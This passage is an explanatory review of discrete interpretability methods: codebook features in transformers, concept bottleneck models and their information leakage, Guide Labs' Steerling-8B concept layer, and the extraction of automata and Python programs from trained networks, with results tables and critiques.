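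The merging of states may explain part of this loss. If two states share a code but have slightly different successors, the network can predict a successor that only one of them allows. The last MLP layer used just 247 of its 10,000 codes, far fewer than the 686 combinations. A shortage of bits does not explain the loss, because naming one of 686 combinations takes only 9.4 bits. Starting with a smaller codebook made accuracy worse, even though most codes ended up unused.

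Quantizing only the attention heads barely reduced performance, but the swaps suggest that the state is stored mainly in the MLPs, which that version leaves continuous. Raising k at every head and MLP also restored performance, but the codebook sizes changed too, so the table does not isolate the effect of k. At k = 128, each MLP layer sums as many codes as it has neurons. Tamkin and colleagues reported precision and swaps only for the version with k = 1, so the 97.1% precision and the 95.82% of valid transitions come from different networks, and they did not establish that one network can have both.

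### Codes in language models

The researchers next tested codebooks on two models of ordinary English. The first had one layer and 21 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. The second had 24 layers and 410 million parameters, and they trained it further on Wikipedia articles from WikiText-103. On the stories, codebooks did little harm. The loss was 1.57 without them, 1.66 with k = 8 at the attention heads and 1.57 with k = 100 at the MLP. Codebooks hurt the larger model's performance more, as the next table shows. Perplexity here is e raised to the power of the loss.

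| Model on WikiText-103 | Codes active per layer | Loss | Perplexity | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million, no codebooks | – | 2.41 | 11.1 | 50.52% |
| 160 million, no codebooks | – | 2.72 | 15.2 | 46.75% |
| 410 million, heads, k = 8 | 128 | 2.74 | 15.5 | 46.68% |
| 410 million, heads, k = 64 | 1,024 | 2.55 | 12.8 | 48.44% |
| 410 million, MLPs, k = 100 | 100 | 3.03 | 20.7 | 42.47% |
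| 410 million, MLPs in 16 parts, k = 64 each | 1,024 | 2.57 | 13.1 | 48.46% |

With k = 8 at the attention heads, the 410-million-parameter model performs about as well as an unconstrained model with 160 million parameters. Tamkin and colleagues call the degradation modest, and accuracy falls by less than four percentage points. But the drop in performance is equivalent to losing about 60% of the parameters, more than the 30% to 50% for SoLU on its own. The constrained model also ran more slowly, generating 7.2 tokens per second with a fast search for the nearest codes and 4.6 without it, compared with 14.8 for the original.

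Some codes have clear themes. In the Wikipedia model, separate codes respond to months after a preposition, names starting with "B", years in the 2000s and units of area such as square miles. The story model has codes for fire, fighting and negative emotions. A code can respond to an unexpected word. For example, the fighting code may activate on "the" and not on the neighbouring word "quarrel", possibly because the network stores information on one token for use at another. On simple patterns that the researchers picked by hand, the Wikipedia model's codes were on average more than 30% more precise than its best neurons.

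Most of the codes made sense in the one-layer models, but many did not in the larger one. Tamkin and colleagues give no percentage for either, so their results don't show how much of the larger model became readable. In their summary for the Stanford AI Lab, they leave open whether people could make sense of the remaining codes with more effort. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which proposes a rival method, criticises codebook features for changing the architecture, slowing the model down and relying mainly on qualitative judgements of interpretability. The last criticism is fair for the language models but less so for the state machine, where the researchers knew the right answers.

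Labelling every code would be a very large job. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, so it has 384 codebooks. Each codebook has 10,000 codes, which makes 3.84 million in total, although some probably never activate.

Codes in other kinds of network have been harder to interpret. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024) examined agents that learn by trial and error using an internal model of their surroundings. In Crafter, a simulated survival game, they found that the codes were inconsistent, were not guaranteed to be unique and did little to separate concepts. The researchers suggest that vector quantization may be fundamentally insufficient for interpretability. Their agents differ too much from language models to settle whether codebooks make language models interpretable,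 but the results show that adding a codebook to a network doesn't always produce readable concepts.

### Steering by topic

Code swaps are harder to evaluate in a language model than in the state machine, because there is no single correct continuation. Tamkin and colleagues therefore tried to change the topic of the model's text. They looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage, and kept those whose other examples shared a topic. They found 18 such codes for football, across eight attention heads.

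They used the models with k = 8 at the attention heads and tried two kinds of edit at every token. The weaker edit replaced the least similar of a head's eight active codes with the topic codes. The stronger one replaced all eight with copies of a single topic code. The table shows how often the Wikipedia model's text mentioned the topic.

| Topic | No edit | Weaker edit | Stronger edit |
|---|---|---|---|
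| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

Given the opening "The team won", the model normally continued with a motor-racing Grand Prix. With the song codes active, it continued with a Grammy for a gospel album. The story model was easier to steer, and even the weaker edit brought in the topic 65% to 100% of the time. The topic often appeared many words after the edit began, where it fitted the sentence. In the ICML version of the paper, Tamkin and colleagues also report steering the gender of pronouns.

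The codes clearly influence the model, but the measurements are rough. Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per condition. If so, the weaker edit raised film mentions from 11 texts to 17, which could be chance. The researchers counted a mention whenever certain words appeared, and the only word for video games was "game", so a text about football could be counted. They also describe the story model's steered text as often incoherent. They did not test their claim that swapping codes is easier than adding a continuous direction, and choosing between a weaker and a stronger edit still involves a small adjustment of strength.

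### What a larger k gives and takes away

At k = 1, a codebook's state is a single code that a reader can look up. A larger k lets the component combine codes, which makes its output more precise and improves the model's predictions, but the reader then has to understand the combination. The steering results hint at this difficulty, since a football code was about half as successful when it was used alongside a head's other codes as when it replaced them all. Tamkin and colleagues did not measure interpretability at different values of k, so the gain in performance is much better documented than the loss of readability.

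Raising k from 8 to 64 at the attention heads removes more than half of the increase in loss that the 410-million-parameter model had at k = 8. But each layer then has 1,024 active codes per token, as many as there are numbers in the model's residual stream. Someone explaining a single prediction would have at least as many items to consider as before, though each would be either on or off.

The bottleneck also becomes much wider. In a summary for the research organisation FAR AI, Tamkin and colleagues say that accuracy usually falls by less than 5% even when the codes carry over 100 times less information than the original activations. That is true of a single codebook at k = 8 compared with a full vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each. But a layer has 16 heads, each with its own codebook, so its codes can carry 16 × 91, or 1,456 bits, and the reduction for the layer is closer to 11-fold.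 At k = 64, a layer's codes could carry about 8,900 bits, more than twice as much as 1,024 activations at 4 bits each.

Codes combine in the residual stream too, even at k = 1. In the first layer of the state-machine network, the four attention heads used 40, 45, 41 and 49 different codes and the MLP used 11. Their sum could take nearly 40 million values, although real sequences would produce only some of them. The next layer receives this sum rather than the separate codes, so its response may depend on combinations that the labels of single codes do not cover. In the language model with codebooks only at its attention heads, the 24 MLPs still add uncoded vectors to the stream, so information can also bypass the codes.

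No larger repetition of the experiment seems to have been published since. ConceptLM was tested in a model with 8 billion parameters, but it adds codes at only one depth. In a model with 160 million parameters, Liu and colleagues found that the codes helped most about three quarters of the way through, and that the codebooks frequently collapsed when placed before the first layer. It is still unknown whether a large model could run on codes at every layer. The two language models that Tamkin and colleagues trained give some reason for doubt, since the larger one lost more performance and had a higher share of puzzling codes. But the models also differed in depth and training text, so comparing them cannot establish a trend with size.

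### Codebooks fitted to an unchanged model

Training with codebooks changes the model, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are therefore interpreting a new network rather than the original. To understand an existing model, researchers can instead record its activations and fit a codebook to them separately. This leaves the model's performance unchanged because the codes are never fed back into it.

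*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CLVQ-VAE. It takes the activations from two layers of a model, such as layers 8 and 12 of BERT, and replaces each lower-layer vector with one of 400 codes. A small decoder then learns to predict the higher-layer vectors. To keep more codes in use during training, the method picks at random among the five nearest codes, with closer ones more likely. The decoder also receives the lower-layer vectors before quantization, which is meant to let the codes concentrate on high-level concepts. Because of this extra input, a good prediction does not prove that the codes contain the information behind it.

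Garg and colleagues tested the codes on people, which few studies of codebooks do. They used 19 film reviews that a model had classified as positive or negative, in some cases wrongly. For each review, they took the word that most influenced the model's decision, found its code and drew a word cloud of other words with that code. Fourteen people saw only the word clouds and guessed how the model had classified each review. They were right 78% of the time, compared with 54% for word clouds from an older clustering method, and they agreed with each other more often. The advantage is encouraging but rests on few examples, since it amounts to about five of the 19 reviews. Guessing which of two classifications the model chose also requires much less understanding than explaining how it chose.

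Four language models also gave CLVQ-VAE the highest average rating, but by a narrower margin. It scored 1.89, while the other methods scored between 1.68 and 1.82, and individual ratings varied by far more than the differences between these averages. According to the abstract, the judges ranked its concepts first in 66.7% of comparisons, but that figure is the share of pairwise comparisons with other methods that CLVQ-VAE won.

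The codes often reflected a review's classification as positive or negative more than a word's meaning. In one model, "entertainment" had different codes in a negative review and a positive one, and the words sharing each code came overwhelmingly from reviews of the same kind. The codes therefore help a reader guess the classification, but they may reveal little about how the model reached it.

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, applied a simpler version to the last layer of several models. Their decoder receives only the codes, and each concept consists of the words that share a code and the average of their vectors. Three language models ranked the concepts against those from two clustering methods, and the codes had the best average rank in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The ranking models were given the predicted label of the model being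 explained and ranked concepts by how well they fitted its output, so this test also favors codes that mirror that label.

The method's clearest advantage was that it used less memory. With 500,000 token vectors, it needed about 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 17.5 for k-means, a standard clustering method. Hierarchical clustering, the other method compared, needed 229 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors and failed on larger sets.

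Yu and colleagues also removed each concept's direction from the vector on which a model based its decision. In six of the nine combinations in their main comparison, this changed the model's confidence more than removing the directions found by clustering. The codes therefore capture something that affects the decision. But a direction is continuous, so removing it does not test whether the model treats the concept as on or off.

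A codebook fitted in this way can also miss information that the model's predictions depend on. Tamkin and colleagues tested this by freezing the 410-million-parameter model, training codebooks only to reproduce its attention outputs, and running the model on the codes. Next-token accuracy fell to 28.4%, compared with 46.2% when the model could adapt to its codebooks. Training the codebooks to improve the frozen model's predictions raised accuracy only to 31.2%. The team did not fully tune the frozen-model versions, and errors can build up over 24 layers, so the loss from describing a single layer with a codebook may be much smaller.

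## Layers made of concepts that people have named

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts before training, whereas researchers who add codebooks to a network have to work out afterward what each code means. They label the training examples with concepts such as "has a red wing", train one layer to predict those concepts, and pass only its predictions to the rest of the network. Each prediction can be either a continuous score or a yes or no. Comparing these two versions using the same concepts is the clearest test of what discreteness itself adds.

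### From photograph to attributes to species

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) applied this older idea to modern image networks. One layer has one neuron per concept, and an added loss trains each neuron to predict its concept. The first part of the network turns the image into concept scores, and the second part turns those scores into an answer.

One of their tasks was to identify 200 species of bird from 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The original attribute labels were noisy, so the researchers set each one by majority vote within a species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings.

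They trained the two halves in three ways. In independent training, the second half learns from the true attributes but receives predicted ones when the model is used. In sequential training, the first half is trained first, and the second half learns from its predictions. In joint training, both halves learn at once, and the loss is the error on the species plus λ times the error on the attributes. When λ is small, training can shift the attribute scores away from the true attributes if that helps to identify the species.

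| Training | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | 80.1% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The ordinary network was not trained to predict the attributes, so its last figure comes from a simple classifier trained to predict them from the network's activations. Choosing the concepts in advance clearly made them easier to recover, but it lowered species accuracy by between two and seven percentage points.

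The effect on accuracy depends on the task. Koh and colleagues also graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The sequential and joint models had a slightly lower typical error (0.418) than the ordinary network (0.441). Radiologists use these same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the task suits the method unusually well.

Named concepts can also help a network to generalise. In one experiment, each bird species appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in the test. The ordinary network's accuracy fell to 37.3%, while the joint model's was 51.8%. Many species share each attribute, so an attribute is harder to confuse with a particular background.

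### Correcting a concept

A person who disagrees with a concept score can change it and see how the answer changes. For the x-rays, replacing two of the ten scores with the radiologists' own values reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, the researchers corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and needed several such corrections to see a large gain. They chose the corrections at random, so many were irrelevant to the bird, but they also assumed that the person correcting the model never makes a mistake.

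Corrections worked best in the independent models, whose second half had learned from true concept values. In one joint x-ray model that gave little weight to the concepts, putting in the true values slightly increased the error, evidently because the second half had learned to use the scores for something other than what their names described.

### What a score of 0.62 can carry

Suppose a network has to tell male northern cardinals from male summer tanagers. Both have red wings, so the label "has a red wing" cannot distinguish them. But if the network's score for that label is always 0.62 for cardinals and 0.71 for tanagers, the second half of the network can separate the two species perfectly with a cut-off at 0.665. A person who reads the score of 0.71 will think the network is fairly sure the wing is red, when the score identifies a tanager.

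This is leakage in its purest form, and it resembles the way SoLU models passed information through small activations. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the information that a soft score ĉ gives about the answer y beyond what the yes-or-no concept c gives:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the two species are equally common, knowing that the wing is red leaves one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the score as well leaves none, so the leakage is one bit. Rounding both scores to 1 would remove the leakage.

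Leakage also undermines corrections. When a birdwatcher looks at a cardinal, confirms that its wing is red and raises the score from 0.62 to 1, the score passes the cut-off. This accurate correction changes the model's prediction from the correct "cardinal" to "tanager".

### Experiments that established leakage

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reduced the x-ray model's concept layer to a single concept. One concept gives little information about the grade, so a real bottleneck should predict it poorly. The paper compared each model with an "oracle" that received the true value of the concept. The table averages the results over the ten concepts.

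| Model | Typical error, one concept | Typical error, all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.69 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the joint model did nearly as well as with ten, and far better than an oracle model given that concept's true value. Its single neuron must therefore have carried much other information about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only method that works as intended. They describe the sequential model's error as similar to the oracle's, but it was lower for nine of the ten concepts, which suggests that the sequential model also leaked information, though less than the joint model.

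In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) confirmed that sequential models leak too. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct answer to both was always no. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, rather than the expected 50%.

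The first network was never trained to predict odd or even, so its training did not require it to encode them. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no. Images that look alike tend to get similar scores, so the scores preserve part of how the data is arranged. A later network can use that arrangement for any task.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a task in which the answer is yes if at least one of two concepts is present. When the first concept is absent, the answer depends entirely on the second, so a model does better if the first concept's score also carries information about the second. This leakage appears as additional structure in the distribution of the scores.

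### Soft scores against hard ones

The obvious remedy is to pass on only 0 or 1 for each concept. Researchers call such concepts hard, and those passed on as continuous scores soft. To compare the two, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts. They drew random planes through the space of pixel values, and each concept was which side of a plane an image fell on. They again had a network predict whether the digit in the image was odd or even.

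| Random concepts | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Converting the soft scores for 100 concepts to yes-or-no values lowered accuracy by 14 points, all of which had come from information that the yes-or-no labels do not contain. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a clearer example. On two datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the answer, accuracy was still high with soft scores. With yes-or-no values it fell to about 50%, as it should when the concepts are irrelevant.

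The table also shows the limits of the remedy. A hundred hard concepts with no meaning still raised accuracy from 50% to 78%, because the answers to enough arbitrary questions narrow down which image the network was given. The bird model's 112 yes-or-no attributes can carry up to 112 bits, far more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species.

Squashing the scores without rounding them seems to have an effect between those of rounding them and leaving them unlimited. In a small artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the true concepts allowed 74.5% accuracy. Unlimited concept scores raised this to 95.9%, while scores passed through a sigmoid raised it only to 89.5%. The joint bird model fits the same pattern. When Koh and colleagues had it pass on sigmoid values instead of its usual unlimited scores, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.6% and corrections worked better.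 They suspect that the sigmoid made training harder, but a smaller leak would also explain both changes.

A designer can also change the loss to discourage leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that ordinary training only requires the concept to be predictable from its unit, so the unit can carry other information too. The paper proposes a "Minimal" version that also requires the unit to be predictable from its concept. Someone who knows only that a wing is red cannot predict whether the unit's score will be 0.62 or 0.71, so this requirement pushes the two values together. A unit that is fully predictable from a yes-or-no concept can take only two values, so training a unit to represent only its labeled concept also makes it nearly discrete.

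### Recovering the lost accuracy

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that hard models usually perform worse than soft ones. Some of the lost accuracy came from leakage, but the drop overstates the leakage because rounding also discards real uncertainty about the concepts. For example, a blurred wing that scores 0.51 and a clear one that scores 0.99 both become 1, so the second half of the network can't give the clear one more weight.

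One way to recover accuracy is to let hard concepts depend on one another. Suppose a photograph shows either a bird with a red wing and a crest (60% likely) or one with neither (40%). If a model samples the two concepts independently, it will pick one without the other 48% of the time, which is impossible here. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), Havasi and colleagues (2022) avoided this by predicting hard concepts one after another, with each prediction depending on the earlier ones. A person's correction to one concept could then update the others. Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2024) replaced this slow sequence with a single joint probability distribution over all the concepts.

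Neither method controls what evidence the network uses. In training, every bird of a species had the same attribute labels, even in photographs that hide the relevant part. A network can therefore predict "curved beak" by identifying the species from its plumage and outputting the beak label for that species. The prediction is correct and discrete, but it isn't based on the beak in the picture. When Margeloiu and colleagues mapped which pixels affected the "wing pattern" score, the map highlighted the whole bird, although they caution that such maps may not suit these models well.

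*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines this problem on the same bird photographs and reports a reference accuracy of only about 37% for concepts alone, compared with 76% to 80% for Koh and colleagues' models. The two figures come from different set-ups, so the gap does not directly measure leakage, but its size makes it doubtful that the attributes explain most of the models' success. Hardening a score limits how much information it can carry, but finding out whether the score reflects the concept it is named after takes a separate check.

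### Incomplete lists and side channels

When a bottleneck passes on only the values of the named concepts, those concepts limit the model's accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues illustrate this with the task of deciding whether at least two of three independent numbers are positive. The model's two concepts are whether the first number is positive and whether the second is. If both are positive or neither is, which happens half the time, the answer is determined. Otherwise the model has to guess. Its accuracy can therefore be at most 75%, which is what a network given exactly those two facts scored. A jointly trained soft model with the same two concepts scored over 90% because its two concept scores also carried information about the third number.

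Adding a spare, unlabelled neuron for the missing concept did not solve the problem. The neuron did not consistently represent the third concept, and in some runs it carried information about the first two.

Designers can instead add a side channel, a direct connection that gives the second half of the network information outside the concepts. This restores accuracy on almost any task, but Koh and colleagues point out that it prevents people from cleanly changing one concept. If a person changes "curved beak" to "straight beak", the side channel may still carry information about the curve. Havasi and colleagues used a hard side channel, which limits how much information it can carry but doesn't give it a meaning. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* concludes that such channels improve performance but harm both interpretability and intervention.

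### Concept layers in language models

Ten concepts may be enough to grade a knee X-ray, but a language model has to write about anything, and nobody can label trillions of words by hand. Earlier text classifiers of this kind used GPT-4 to label their data. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) avoids the expense of GPT-4 labelling and can handle classification datasets of over 500,000 examples. It trains individual neurons to represent specific concepts and extends the approach from classifying text to generating it.

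The largest attempt so far is Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), an open language model with 8 billion parameters. The start-up trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, and nearly all the figures that follow come from the company itself. Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens a block at a time instead of predicting tokens one by one. Its concept layer, just before the output, has about 33,000 named concepts and about 100,000 that the model learned without names. Guide Labs assigned meanings to some of the unnamed concepts after training, as researchers do with codes.

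The named concepts came from an automated pipeline, which reduced hundreds of millions of tags on documents to the final list and then labelled the training text. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical report, describes the layer as splitting the model's state h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Each concept contributes a learned vector multiplied by a continuous score between 0 and 1. The output step is linear, so the score of every candidate token is exactly the sum of what each part contributes. After the last stage of training, the concept layer is sparse, with at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts active for each token.

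The residual is a side channel, defined as whatever the concepts leave out. When all three parts are present, they therefore add up to the original state, and the layer blocks no information. Guide Labs randomly removes the residual during training so that the model relies on it less. The company considered dropping it altogether, but smaller trial models lost too much capability without it.

### How much of a prediction the concepts explain

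Guide Labs says in its release post that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concepts, and the technical report gives a final figure of 87.6%. Both figures include the unnamed concepts, so they are an upper limit on the share that passes through named concepts.

Guide Labs calculates the share from absolute values, which can also overstate the concepts' importance. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a token's score, the unknown ones subtract 4.9, and the residual adds 0.5. The concepts' share is then 9.9 out of 10.4, or 95%, even though they nearly cancel out and the residual supplies 0.5 of the net 0.6. Guide Labs' release post includes a better check, in which removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

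Leakage is another worry, and Guide Labs cites Mahinpei and colleagues on it. Early in training, Guide Labs fed the true concept labels forward instead of the model's own scores, as in independent training. It phased this out entirely by the end of training, so the output step learned to use soft scores, which can carry extra information. Another loss term discourages overlap between the known and unknown parts, but it removes only linear correlation. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that uncorrelated concept units can still reveal one another's concepts.

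Some evidence suggests that the names fit the concepts. For a sample of named concepts, a language model compared each name with the tokens that the concept most strongly promotes, and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. The concept scores also detected the pipeline's labels in new text with an AUC of 96.2%, where 50% is chance. Both results are fairly good, but neither test would reveal a leak, because a score can track its label closely while its exact value also encodes other information.

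### Performance and steering

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The table shows four of those models, all from 2023 and 2024. The last column leaves out GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Model | Average, seven benchmarks | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
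| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's lead over the two older models depends entirely on GSM8K, where its score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 in the last stage of training. That stage added a lot of mathematics to the data, so the comparison is better evidence about training data than about concept layers.

A fairer test compares models that differ only in the concept layer. Guide Labs trained such pairs at small sizes and reports that the layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays constant with scale. This trend is hard to extrapolate to Steerling-8B, because the largest of these models used about 1/250 of its computing power, and because the concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest models but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The fitted curves also imply that models with the layer would eventually outperform those without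 it, which is probably an artifact of the fit.

Users can steer the model by adding a concept's vector to its internal state. After the main training run, this brought out the intended concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59 for quality). About a third of the concepts failed to activate at any strength. Although the model has a built-in vector for each concept, it had to learn separately how to respond to such changes. Guide Labs trained it specifically to do this, which raised the concept score to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06.

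## Networks that can be rewritten as programs

Steerling-8B attaches names to one layer and leaves the rest of its computation continuous. A stricter design makes every intermediate state a discrete variable. Each step then has finitely many possible inputs and outputs, so we can write it as a table or a series of if-statements. This lets us convert the whole trained network into code. Researchers have done this for small networks on short tasks. The code is sometimes as simple as what a programmer would write, but it often runs to hundreds of lines.

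### Recurrent networks as finite automata

The idea of rewriting a network as a program is older than the transformer. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a vector, its hidden state, after each one. Its discrete counterpart is the deterministic finite automaton, a finite state machine like the one Tamkin and colleagues used to test codebooks, but without the random choices. As *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) explains, the automaton's current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state. Two states are enough to track parity, meaning whether a sequence of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s.

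| Current state | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
| Odd | Odd | Even |

Starting from "even", the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 leads to odd, odd, even and odd.

The procedure in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) recovers such a machine from a trained network. It first treats the hidden state after each input sequence as a separate state, which gives 15 states for sequences of up to three bits, counting the empty one. If the network has learned parity, these hidden states might fall into two tight groups, and merging each group into one state leaves the two rows of the table. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) traces this kind of clustering to work by Giles and colleagues in 1991 and 1992.

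Zeng, Goodman and Smyth (1993) instead forced the hidden state to take finitely many values. This should help with long inputs, because small errors in a continuous state can build up until the state lies between two groups. Wang and Niepert took a similar approach in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019). Their network learns a set of states and computes the probability of moving to each one. To extract an automaton, researchers run the trained network on examples and keep the most frequent transitions between the learned states. The automaton matches the network exactly only in the limit where every probability becomes 0 or 1. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) extended the tests to sentiment analysis, image classification and text categorization. It also included tests on balanced parentheses,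 which require an external memory because no finite set of states can count unlimited nesting.

*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* reports that extraction is much harder from gated recurrent networks such as LSTMs, and cites only one known earlier study that extracted automata from naturally occurring data. Large alphabets are another obstacle because the table needs a column for every symbol. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this with automata that accept very large or infinite alphabets.

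### From hidden states to Python

A table of states can be exact without showing the rule behind it. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, therefore tried to turn such tables into short programs. Their method, MIPS, searches for a small recurrent network that learns a task perfectly. It then simplifies the network's weights, groups its hidden states and looks for a pattern in the positions of the groups.

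One network that added binary numbers had four groups, which MIPS represented as two bits, one for the output digit and one for the carry. In other networks, the groups lay on an evenly spaced grid, so MIPS could represent them as integers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 are all 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then searches for short formulas to replace the tables with Python code. For binary addition, it found the usual method of carrying digits. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones much longer than those in the tests.

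MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including computing the parity of all bits so far. The researchers had already dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so in the other 30, MIPS failed to extract a program from a network that had learned the task. The solved tasks are fairly simple, and 14 of them only require copying a number from the input or adding up numbers.

The failures had two main causes. Some networks had hidden states that nearly formed a grid, but noise or nonlinearity put a few of them in the wrong place. A few wrong entries in a table are enough to make a search for an exact formula fail. Other networks, such as those trained to find which number had occurred most often, stored continuous quantities, so MIPS had no finite set of states to find. A network can track a majority with a running score, and ordinary training does little to make that score change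 in equal steps.

### Transformer Programs

A transformer is harder to convert into a program because its components all add their outputs to the same residual stream, where they can overlap. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, redesigned the transformer so that the trained network converts directly into Python. They based the design on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer.

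In a Transformer Program, the residual stream is a row of separate slots, most of which hold one categorical variable each. A variable with k possible values is stored as k numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. Each component writes its result to a new slot, so results never mix. For example, a network with two attention heads might start with two variables, the token and its position, and add one per head. If each variable has 10 possible values, the stream then has 40 numbers per token.

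A categorical attention head in a Transformer Program copies from a single position, whereas an ordinary head takes a weighted average over many. It selects one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A yes-or-no table specifies which value of the key variable matches each value of the query variable. The head then copies the value variable from the nearest matching position, or from the start of the sequence if nothing matches. Separate numerical heads count matching positions, and the MLPs act as lookup tables with two inputs.

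These choices are discrete, so training runs into the same missing gradients as a codebook. Where codebooks usually rely on the straight-through estimator, Friedman and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces each choice with a mixture of all the options. Each option i has a learned score φᵢ. At every training step, the method adds random noise gᵢ to the score and gives the option this weight:

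wᵢ = exp((φᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((φⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The noise makes training try different options, and the temperature τ controls how evenly the mixture is spread. Suppose two options have totals of 1.0 and 0.5 after the noise is added. At τ = 3, their weights are 54% and 46%, but at τ = 0.1 they are 99.3% and 0.7%. Friedman and colleagues lower τ from 3 to 0.01 during training, then keep only the highest-scoring option for each choice. The mixture has usable gradients throughout training, but it can behave quite differently from the final program until τ is very low.

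### A program in four lines

One of their networks learned to continue sequences of alternating letters and numbers. Given "b3c4a3c", it should output 4, the number that followed the earlier "c". If the last letter has not occurred before, it should output "unknown". The network had two layers, each with one attention head, and no MLPs. The extracted Python spells out a case for each position and letter, but it amounts to four lines:

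```
1  rule 1: from position i, select position i - 1
2  before = token at the selected position
3  rule 2: from token t, select the nearest position where before is t
4  found = token at the selected position
```

The first head carries out lines 1 and 2, which store the preceding token at every position.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
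| Before | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

The second head carries out lines 3 and 4. At position 7, the token is "c", and "before" is "c" only at position 4, so the head copies the token at that position, 4. If the sequence ended in "d" instead, no position would match, so the head would copy the start marker, and the output step would turn that into "unknown". The program made no errors on the test set. Researchers had already found the same two-step pattern, known as an induction head, in ordinary transformers.

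The learned code has one rule that a programmer would be unlikely to write. At position 9, the first head copies the start marker instead of the token at position 8. This is harmless because position 9 can only hold a final letter, and the program matches letters only against values stored at the numbers. But a reader has to work that out before trusting the program.

### Performance against standard transformers

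Friedman and colleagues also tried seven algorithmic tasks, with sequences of up to 16 tokens for checking brackets and up to 8 for the rest. On five tasks, including sorting and reversing, the best program got over 99% of output tokens right. On the hardest, listing tokens by how often they occur, the best program got only 75.7% right.

Transformer Programs became less accurate when the length and vocabulary of the shorter tasks doubled to 16. Standard transformers also got worse, but in the hardest setting the Transformer Program was more than 50 percentage points behind. Standard transformers did better on most tasks. The exceptions involved counting, for which Transformer Programs have built-in heads.

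The results on English text were closer. The first row of the table gives an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the other rows give accuracy. The baseline uses individual words without their context.

| Task | Word baseline | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Question type | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
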